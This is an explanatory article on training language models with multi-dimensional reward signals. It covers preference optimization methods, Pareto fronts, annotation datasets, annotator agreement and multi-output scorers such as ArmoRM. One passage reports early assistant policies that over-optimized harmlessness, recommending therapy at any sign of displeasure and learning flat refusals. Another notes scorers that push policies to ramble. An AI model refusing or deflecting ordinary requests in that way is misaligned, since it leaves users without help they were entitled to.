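# Multi-dimensional reward signals for language models: scoring sampled responses on several preferences at once

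## What it means to score a response on several dimensions

A multi-dimensional reward signal gives a language model's response separate scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Developers use these scores to train the model and to see what the training has changed. The older practice is to give each response a single score for overall quality. Separate scores also let developers measure whether a gain on one quality comes with a loss on another. Such a loss may occur because the goals themselves conflict. It may also come from the prompts, the scoring tool, the particular model that wrote the responses, or a sample that was too small.

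### Training a language model from preferences

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and so to every complete response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that adjusts behaviour using rewards, a *policy* is anything that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. A language model in training is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy. Two rollouts of the same prompt usually differ, and training from preferences uses those differences.

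*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people mark the better one, and use these judgments to train a second network, the *reward model*, which assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to any response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model further so that its responses receive higher scores.

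People who mark pairs supply no numbers, so the reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will prefer each one 50% of the time. If the first response scores one point higher, the predicted chance that people will prefer it is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ is the other. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

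The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the result. Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the best policy either. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. This is true of each dimension that a developer scores this way.

A reward model has seen a limited sample of responses, and a policy trained hard against it can end up writing text unlike anything in that sample. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

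$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own rollouts. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Some developers barely use it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the coefficient at 0.001. Since the divergence was typically below 100, the penalty was less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

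Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: multiply the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $\rho_w$ for the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the preferred response, that is, how many times more probable the response has become since training began, and $\rho_l$ for the same ratio on the other response. The loss for one pair is then

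$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with larger steps on pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. DPO can train on a fixed set of pairs without sampling new responses. But each pair has only one preference label, so someone has to decide beforehand which response to prefer when one is more helpful and the other is safer.

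Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, keeps the scores and compares rollouts with their neighbours. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, sampled 64 rollouts per question, scored each one, and gave rollout $i$ the *advantage*

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a further network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect; GRPO uses the group average instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out the price: because the advantage is entirely relative, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods. The drift penalty goes directly into the loss. With several rewards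 per rollout, it also matters whether one normalizes before or after adding them up.

### The reward vector and the Pareto front

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which predates its use on language models, the reward function returns a list with one entry per objective. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, write it for language models as $\mathbf{r}(x,y)=\langle r_1(x,y),\dots,r_k(x,y)\rangle$. This list is the *reward vector*, and each entry belongs to one *dimension*, such as helpfulness. The entries come from a *scorer*, which can be a trained reward model, a language model prompted to act as judge, or a program that checks the output.

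Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest in the loft. The policy produces four rollouts, and a scorer marks each from 0 to 10 on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The numbers are invented. The last two columns give weighted sums, with the weights listed in that order.

| Rollout | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Truthfulness | Plain sum | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
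|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed instructions, no precautions | 9 | 4 | 8 | 21 | **7.8** | 5.8 |
| B: declines, advises calling pest control | 3 | 10 | 8 | 21 | 5.4 | **8.2** |
| C: shorter instructions with precautions | 7 | 8 | 8 | **23** | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| D: instructions plus a false claim that wasps reuse old nests | 7 | 7 | 3 | 17 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

One reward vector *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good on every dimension and strictly better on at least one. C dominates D because they tie on helpfulness and C scores higher on every other dimension. No other rollout dominates another. A has the highest helpfulness, B has the highest harmlessness, and C beats A where A is weak and B where B is weak. A, B and C therefore form the *Pareto front*, the set of rollouts that no other rollout dominates.

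The front depends on which responses were sampled. Without C, rollout D would have been on it despite its false claim, because D is safer than A and more helpful than B. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about trained models, where the true front is unknown and we know only the best that a given training procedure can reach. The points on a front can be policies or individual rollouts. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines the front over policies, each with its expected reward vector. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) defines it for any set of vectors. The table applies that broader definition to rollouts, so its front compares answers to one prompt rather than averages over many.

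Dominance leaves A, B and C unranked. Ranking them requires *scalarization*, a function that turns the reward vector into one number, usually a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i$. A wins when helpfulness weighs more than twice as much as harmlessness, B wins when harmlessness weighs more than twice as much as helpfulness, and C wins in between. The weight on truthfulness doesn't affect the order of these three rollouts, since they all score 8 on it. D loses to C under any positive weights.

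Weights can also be negative. Wang and colleagues trained a model to accept weights in its prompt. In one example, it summarized *Romeo and Juliet* with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity. The summary was 140 characters long, compared with 869 for one from a model trained with DPO. However, weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto front.

### What a single score hides

A and B both total 21, although one is a thorough answer that could put somebody in hospital and the other is a safe refusal of little use. Under GRPO with the plain sum as reward, the group mean is 20.5 and the standard deviation is 2.18, so A and B each get an advantage of +0.23, while C gets +1.15 and D gets −1.61. The update therefore reinforces the dangerous answer as much as the refusal. A developer who watched only the average total could not tell whether the policy was drifting towards A or B.

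A conference presentation of *Safe RLHF*, a training method that handles helpfulness and harmlessness separately, gives a starker example with two responses to a request for help in becoming a serial killer. The slides label the refusal "safe but helpless" and the compliant reply "unsafe but helpful".

Combining the scores into one also makes a system harder to correct. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. With a single score, its developers learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451, which barely helps them understand the robot's choice. With separate scores, they learn that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. They can then dispute that estimate, or accept it and decide that saving the vase was worth the added risk to the dog.

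Scoring overall preference can also reward a falsehood. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how American presidential elections work. The models scored a fluent answer with wrong electoral college figures well above a better answer that admitted ignorance. People had written both answers, unlike the model-written text in the training data, which may explain part of the failure. Still, in all three of the confident mistakes that Bai and colleagues singled out on this test set, a polished but misleading answer scored higher than an honest but unhelpful one.

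Any choice between two responses implies some weighting of helpfulness against harm, so some researchers hold that a single score is enough. Keeping the scores separate lets a developer set that weighting after seeing the responses and change it later, and it lets other people see what the weighting was.

### From two datasets to many rewards

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained an assistant on two kinds of human judgment. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply. The researchers then trained a series of reward models, each on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, which means it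 usually ranked those pairs in the wrong order.

The trained policies also had problems. Early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness, and they attributed this partly to their data. Workers had marked the worst reply and continued the conversation from it, so after the first turn the data contained no examples of good answers to harmful requests. Flat refusals were easy to learn and scored well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

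When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Some of the tension therefore came from the reward model's limited capacity, and some from the labels. The worse-than-chance result also arose partly because the two datasets contain different prompts. When a user is trying to extract something harmful, the more helpful reply is usually more harmful too. Anthropic kept the two kinds of data apart in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which starts from a model trained on helpfulness feedback alone.

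*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) splits the signal further. Annotators marked errors in answers to factual questions, and the researchers used the marks to train three reward models. One scores the relevance of each part of a sentence, one the factuality of each sentence, and one the completeness of the whole answer. The completeness model picked the better answer of a pair 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a model of overall preference on its own pairs. Because the two figures are based on different labels, they suggest but don't prove that narrower questions are easier to score.

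The policy could then be trained on different mixtures of the rewards. Cutting the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, with the other weights fixed, increased the average answer length from 75 to 110 and raised factuality from 0.76 to 0.86, while relevance fell from 0.64 to 0.43. With no relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages and its completeness score rose sharply. The gain in overall quality over ordinary RLHF was modest. Annotators preferred the fine-grained model on 30.5% of 200 test questions and the ordinary RLHF model on 24.5%, a gap of about twelve questions that could be due to chance.

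Every new set of weights in this scheme requires another training run. To avoid this, Rame and colleagues trained one model per reward from a shared starting point and averaged the models' parameters in whatever proportion a user wanted. Wang and colleagues instead put the proportions into the prompt of a single model.

### The steps of the work

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the preparation of training data into producing responses, evaluating them and turning the evaluations into a training signal. Scoring on several dimensions adds checks between these stages, and the order matters because an early mistake can later look like a trade-off.

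1. Choose the dimensions, and collect labels for each.
2. Build a scorer that returns a reward vector.
3. Check that its entries measure different things. A judge impressed by a fluent answer may mark it up on everything.
4. Sample many rollouts per prompt and see whether high scores on one dimension go with low scores on another.
5. Vary the prompts, to find out whether a conflict holds in general or only for requests of a certain kind.
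6. Decide how to combine the scores, for one fixed trade-off or for a range of them.
7. Train the policy on the result.
8. Test the trained policy with scorers that took no part in its training.

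## Choosing the dimensions and collecting the labels

In the wasp-nest example, the answer that recommended pest control got 3 for helpfulness. Another scorer might have given it 7, reasoning that the user needs a professional. The score depends on instructions written before scoring began. Those instructions also determine whether safety gets its own score, whether annotators rate answers or compare them, and how finely they distinguish levels of quality.

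### Where the dimensions come from

One option is to rate every answer on the same general attributes. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators in the United States rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity and verbosity describe an answer but don't measure how good it is. A 4 on verbosity means the answer is long-winded, so a developer has to decide whether to reward, penalize or ignore verbosity. The same group at Nvidia later dropped the attributes. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for one overall preference between two answers, on a scale from −3 to 3.

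*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. For each of 63,967 prompts, it collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each score. Truthfulness here means getting the facts right and honesty means admitting uncertainty where appropriate, so a lucky guess stated with full confidence is truthful but not honest.

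A developer who cares mainly about the conflict between two goals can collect separate labels for just those two. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) did this for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 19 categories of harm and grading any harm as minor, moderate or severe. They then compared two answers to the same prompt on each goal separately.

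Rubrics instead set new criteria for each prompt. A rubric for the wasp question might award 3 points for telling the user to wait until dusk and 5 for warning people with allergies, and deduct 4 for claiming that wasps reuse old nests. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical conversations, works this way. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians helped produce 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *WildFeedback* (2024) used a looser version, in which a judge compared five answers with a checklist in its prompt.

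When each prompt has its own rubric, the scorer doesn't have to work out what counts as a correct answer to, say, a question about wasps. But scores on criteria for wasps can't be averaged with scores on criteria for tax returns unless someone also assigns each criterion to a shared heading, such as accuracy or safety. HealthBench does this, and adding up the points under each heading gives a reward vector.

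| Dataset | What annotators record | Annotators | Size | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five attributes, 0 to 4 | About 1,000 people | 21,362 answers | Weighted κ of 0.43 to 0.79 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | One overall preference, −3 to 3 | Over 6,400 people | 40,476 pairs | Weighted κ of 0.89 |
| UltraFeedback | Four aspects, 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | 255,864 answers | 59.7% with people, on overall comparisons |
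| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety labels, plus separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness | 28 people assisted by GPT-4 | 265,000 answers, 166,800 preferences | 82% to 88% |

### How far annotators agree

The κ in the table is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Two people who agree on 75% of two-way choices, where chance gives 50%, have a kappa of 0.5. For rating scales, researchers often use a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 3 against a 4.

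Wang, Dong and colleagues published their figures at several stages. The table below gives the figures from the first and last stages, and each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the released data.

| Attribute | Kappa at first | Kappa in released data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
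| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Part of the rise came from better instructions. Early on, for example, nobody had told annotators whether coherence covered the previous turns of a conversation. The rest came from discarding labels. The researchers used up to five annotators per answer, kept the three who agreed most, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. These steps removed about half of all annotations. The final kappas therefore measure agreement only among the labels that were kept, and two people rating a new answer would agree less often. HelpSteer3-Preference used similar filters, so its 0.89 also overstates the agreement to expect on new answers.

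Without such filtering, agreement about harm is moderate. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited *Helpful and Harmless*, the Anthropic data described earlier, and a second round of annotation on 400 examples gave a kappa of 0.50. Annotators labeled 184 answers unhelpful in one round and 183 in the other, but these were often different answers. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) selected prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and annotators reached a kappa of 0.55 on whether those prompts were harmful. They also reversed the original dataset's label on 27.5% of the prompts, but because these were chosen for being hard, that rate is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

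The agreement percentages for the other two datasets also need careful interpretation. Ji and colleagues report 82.3% agreement between crowdworkers and GPT-4, but the crowdworkers saw GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning before they decided. Cui and colleagues asked three students to name a winner or a tie in 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the students 59.7% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (55% to 58%), while chance agreement would be 33%. But only a quarter of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the students judged only which answer was better overall, so nobody checked whether people would give the same honesty scores as GPT-4.

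### What the wording measures

The effect of a definition is clearest in refusals. The helpfulness guidelines by Ji and colleagues include an example in which a user asks how to hurt people with sulphuric acid. One answer refuses, explains the danger and gives first aid for burns, while the other just says sorry. The first is rated more helpful because it contains more relevant information. If the second had given working instructions, it would probably have been rated more helpful instead, as the compliant reply was in the serial-killer example from *Safe RLHF*. According to the guidelines, an accurate, detailed answer about bomb-making does perfectly on everything except safety.

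HelpSteer2 is less clear about how to grade refusals. Its lowest helpfulness grade is for an answer that completely misses what the user wanted, and an annotator who took that literally could give it to every refusal. But Wang, Dong and colleagues also told annotators to rate an answer that declines for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts. A justified refusal can therefore score well when the model lacks information, but annotators have to guess how to grade a refusal made to avoid harm.

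Suppose the model, the prompt and all four answers stayed the same, but the definition of helpfulness gave credit for pointing the user to a safe alternative, raising the pest-control answer's helpfulness score from 3 to 7. Its scores would then be 7, 10 and 8, against 7, 8 and 8 for the compromise answer, which gives shorter instructions with precautions. The compromise answer had the highest total before, but the pest-control answer would now dominate it, so it would drop off the Pareto front. The safest answer would score two points lower on helpfulness than the most helpful one, instead of six.

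How dimensions are defined matters when researchers report a conflict between them. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a judge score helpfulness from 1 to 5 and found that over 30% of answers to safety prompts got a 1. They trace this to the prompts. A definition of helpfulness that gives no credit for a good refusal would produce the same pattern, so it would be worth rescoring the same answers under a definition that gives credit for one.

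Safety labels also depend on how the standard is worded. *CourtGuard* (2026) judged PKU-SafeRLHF answers by a different safety standard, and some labels flipped. Most of these were for borderline answers that neutrally stated facts someone could use to do harm. Such an answer counts as informative under one standard and as enabling a crime under the other.

### Ratings or comparisons

Comparing two answers is easier than grading one, because annotators don't have to remember what each score means. Splitting the comparison by dimension seems to make it easier still. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.53% on which was safer, but only 61.65% when they had to combine both into one verdict. If chance agreement is 50%, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. On inspection, the researchers accepted under 80% of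 the combined labels, compared with at least 90% of the separate ones. Workers still found it hard to ignore safety while judging helpfulness, and the team had to write guides with examples.

Better labels should produce better models, but Ji and colleagues' experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. They trained a model from the Llama 3 family on each kind of label and compared each result with the starting model. The model trained on separate labels won 87.8% of comparisons on helpfulness and 92.5% on harmlessness, while the one trained on combined labels won 82.5% and 86.8%. However, they used the Safe RLHF algorithm for the separate labels and ordinary RLHF for the combined ones, so the higher win rates could come from the labels, the algorithm or both.

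The safer of two answers may still be dangerous, which is a serious weakness of comparisons. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model flagged 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe. In one pair, a user asks how to hide a license plate to steal petrol. The preferred answer suggests where to put the plate, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. Anthropic's data had the opposite problem, with 87.2% of rejected answers classified as safe. Keeping only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one left 16% of the first dataset and 8% of the second. These percentages depend on how one model classifies safety, and a more lenient filter would have kept more pairs. Even so, a policy trained on the unfiltered pairs would often learn to prefer one harmful answer to another.

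Comparisons alone can't show whether an answer is safe, because the Bradley-Terry formula has no zero point. PKU-SafeRLHF therefore also labels each answer as safe or unsafe, and the comparisons rank answers that have the same label.

Ratings use a fixed scale, but annotators drift in how they apply it. Wang, Dong and colleagues reduced the drift by having each person rate both answers to a prompt in succession, so that they compared the answers as they rated them. Annotators can also drift when they compare answers on a strength scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one contractor mostly said that one answer was clearly better, while those from another mostly gave scores near a tie. The second group handled all the non-English prompts, so the difference may come from the prompts or from the training each contractor gave.

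### How many things did people rate?

Rating responses on five dimensions may not measure five separate qualities. In HelpSteer2, correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.943, so either one accounts for 89% of the variance in the other. The definitions make a high correlation likely. Annotators rated helpfulness as overall quality, and correctness included whether the answer covered everything the user had asked for, so an answer that leaves out half the task loses points on both.

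A rough calculation suggests that the annotators added to the overlap. If each released score averages three ratings, the kappas imply a reliability of about 0.92 for both attributes. With independent errors, the correlation between the two scores could not exceed about 0.92 even if they measured the same thing, but the observed correlation is slightly higher. The same person rated both attributes, so an annotator who was harsh on an answer's helpfulness was probably harsh on its correctness too. The judges that now replace annotators show a similar halo effect.

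Verbosity and complexity are only weakly related to helpfulness, so HelpSteer2 measures at least two distinct qualities and perhaps three, with coherence in between. The dataset is of almost no use for studying a trade-off between helpfulness and correctness.

The correlations also depend on which models wrote the answers. In the first HelpSteer dataset, helpfulness correlated with correctness at 0.853 and with coherence at 0.635. HelpSteer2 used stronger models, whose answers were nearly always coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that once answers were reliably coherent, helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. The annotators and procedures also differed between the two datasets, so the models may not explain the whole change in the correlations. Both sets of correlations pool answers to different prompts, which can hide conflicts between attributes within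 a single prompt's answers.

Narrower dimensions can overlap too. Among the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF, economic crime and white-collar crime correlate at 0.55, and Ji and colleagues found that finer categories were harder to distinguish. Preference Dissection, a dataset that *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) draws on, has 29 criteria for 5,240 examples, which makes 406 pairs of criteria to check for overlap. Many of the criteria will also be irrelevant to any given prompt.

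HelpSteer2's annotation form suggests a sensible compromise between broad and narrow labels. Annotators gave a broad correctness rating and ticked boxes under it for false information, irrelevant information, missing information and failure to correct a mistaken premise. Developers can merge narrow labels later, but splitting a broad one requires going back to the annotators.

### The fault in UltraFeedback's overall scores

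GPT-4 scored each UltraFeedback answer on the four aspects, gave it an overall score from 1 to 10, and wrote a critique of it. In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, looked through the highest-scoring answers and found that some with a score of 10 had scathing critiques.

By then Hugging Face had trained a popular open model, Zephyr-7B-beta, on data with this fault. It had made the DPO pairs by taking the answer with the highest overall score as the preferred one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. Taking the maximum makes a rare error much more damaging, because a terrible answer with a mistaken 10 beats every answer with a correct 9, and training then makes the worst answer in the group more likely. Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four aspect scores and trained its own model, Notus, on them. The UltraFeedback team corrected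 the dataset that December.

The separate scores made the fault easy to find. An overall score of 10 clearly contradicts aspect scores of 1 and 2, and a short program could have listed every such case before training. With only the overall score, a developer would have had to read the answers to find these cases.

The episode also complicates one argument for separate scores. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four aspect scores and another on the overall score, adding the same other datasets to both. On human comparisons not used in training, the model trained on the average picked the preferred answer 65.2% of the time, and the model trained on the overall score 62.0%. They suggest that scoring aspects separately gives a more precise assessment, or that it helped GPT-4 to see four answers at once, which it did only when scoring aspects. If they used the uncorrected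 overall scores, the fault in those scores could also explain the difference.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Much new research still uses these older labels. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) uses UltraFeedback and its 1-to-10 prompt, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's data from 2022, and Huang and colleagues take prompts from SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Researchers who need more scores tend to get them from models. The second of these papers, for instance, uses a reward model to add humour as a third objective. Song describes a general move from human annotators to model judges, driven by cost and by how often people disagree on complex tasks.

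New human labelling has become more specialized. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience to judge code, and they could search the web but not consult a language model. However, each annotator gave only an overall preference, and the researchers had already filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers, so the dataset is of little use for studying the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers studying that trade-off mostly go back to PKU-SafeRLHF, whose answers come from small Llama models with only basic instruction training. Conflicts between its labels may be due to the limits of those models, and a stronger model might find an answer that is both safe and useful.

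## Building a scorer with several outputs

Nobody has rated the rollouts that a policy generates during training, so developers need a scorer that generalizes from labelled answers to new ones. The scorer also has to be fast. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 rollouts per question, and scoring that many on five dimensions would require 320 scores per question before the policy could be updated.

### One model per dimension

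The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each dimension, as Wu and colleagues did for relevance, factuality and completeness. Each model can have its own training data and size, and a developer can replace one without changing the others. But every sampled response has to pass through every model, and three models of 8 billion parameters need about 48 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter.

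In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025) built scorers for seven dimensions: accuracy and engagement in mathematics, the same two in programming tutorials, and helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness in general questions. Their scorers are *process reward models*, which score a response after each step instead of once at the end, so using several gives a developer a reward vector for every step.

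To label step $t$ of a mathematical solution with $n$ steps, the researchers started from a rating $r_t$ of the step itself. They then had a model finish the solution $M$ times from that point, and added credit for each finish that reached the right answer:

$$V_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(r_t+\gamma^{\,n-t}z_m\right)$$

Here $z_m$ is 1 if finish $m$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks the credit for steps far from the end. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and three of four finishes are correct, a sound step ($r_t=1$) two steps from the end has a target of $1+0.81\times0.75=1.61$. The process reward model learns to predict each step's target.

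Engagement has no right answer, so its labels come from a judge. In mathematics, a step counted as engaging if the judge approved most of the finished solutions that continued from it. In tutoring, finishing a conversation takes a real student, so the judge rated the conversation so far. For general answers, which have no clear steps, the researchers used reward models trained on complete answers to score partial ones. Some of the seven scores therefore predict how a response will turn out, while others describe what has been written so far.

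The researchers tested the scorers by having a model write several candidates for each step and keeping the one with the highest score. Selecting for accuracy raised accuracy in mathematics from 0.685 to 0.763 but lowered engagement from 0.513 to 0.472. In tutoring, the same selection lowered engagement from 0.338 to 0.266. Selecting for honesty improved truthfulness slightly more than selecting for truthfulness did (0.338 against 0.330), so those two scorers may have learned much the same thing even though they are separate models.

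Shen and colleagues also trained one process reward model on data for all seven dimensions. It improved writing on every dimension compared with no guidance, but never beat the best specialist. Sharing a network therefore reduced quality somewhat here, but meant running one model instead of seven.

A scorer uses less memory when all dimensions share one large network and each has its own small output layer, or *head*. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask good research questions, pairs a frozen language model with one small head per objective. The heads need only about 300 MB of memory.

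### ArmoRM: 19 scores and a gate

The reference design for a scorer with several outputs is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They took an ordinary reward model, built on Llama-3 8B for an earlier project, froze its network, and attached a new layer with 19 outputs.

To score a response, the network reads the prompt and response together and produces 4,096 numbers at the last token. Call this list of features $f(x,y)$. A matrix $W$ turns it into 19 scores, and training finds the matrix that minimizes the squared distance from the ratings $\mathbf r$:

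$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W^\top f(x,y)-\mathbf r\big\|^2$$

HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback, which is a similar dataset for programming, each supplied five kinds of rating. The other four outputs are a safety label from the BeaverTails dataset and three scores for overall quality. No answer has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also skips missing ratings when training a newer kind of scorer, which predicts a probability distribution over reward vectors instead of a single vector.

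Because the network is frozen, the problem splits into 19 separate regressions. The researchers could save the features once and solve the regressions on a CPU. However, each output is trained only on its own data. The safety output was trained on 30,000 BeaverTails examples, so its score for a piece of code is an extrapolation.

Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with the verbosity score, so a policy trained on any mixture of them would learn to ramble. The correction subtracts a multiple of verbosity from each score:

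$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}},\qquad \text{with }\lambda_i\text{ chosen so that } \operatorname{Corr}(r_i',\,r_{\text{verbose}})=0$$

With Pearson correlation, $\lambda_i$ is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues instead used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, with UltraFeedback as the reference data.

Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.15, verbosity has a standard deviation of 0.10, and their correlation is 0.6. Then $\lambda$ is $0.6\times0.15/0.10=0.9$. A long answer that scores 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.55 for verbosity gets an adjusted score of $0.75-0.9\times0.55=0.255$. A short answer that scores 0.70 and 0.40 gets 0.34, so it now ranks above the long one.

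This correction removes only the correlation with predicted verbosity ratings, which aren't quite the same as length. A zero correlation across UltraFeedback doesn't imply a zero correlation on other data, or among the rollouts of one prompt. And $\lambda_i$ is the same for every prompt, so the correction penalizes verbosity as heavily when the user requests a detailed tutorial as when they ask a yes-or-no question. The source of the correlation is also unclear. In HelpSteer2, people's ratings of verbosity were almost unrelated to their ratings of helpfulness, so the model-written labels or the network's features are more likely sources than human taste.

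The last part of ArmoRM is a *gate*, a small network that reads the prompt's features $f(x)$ and returns 19 weights. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1. The final score is

$$R=g(f(x))^\top \mathbf r'$$

A gate automatically selects between weightings like those in the wasp-nest table. It might put little weight on safety for an algebra problem and a lot for a question about insecticide. The gate's only input is the prompt, so all rollouts of one prompt get the same weights, and ArmoRM still scores them with a plain weighted sum.

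Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss on $\beta R$, where $\beta$ is a learned multiplier that starts at 100. The multiplier is needed because the scores are so close together. With a gap of 0.05, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer is 51% without the multiplier and 99% with a multiplier of 100. The gate's weights reflect the preferences of whoever labelled those pairs. A developer who wants a different trade-off can discard the gate and weight the 19 scores directly.

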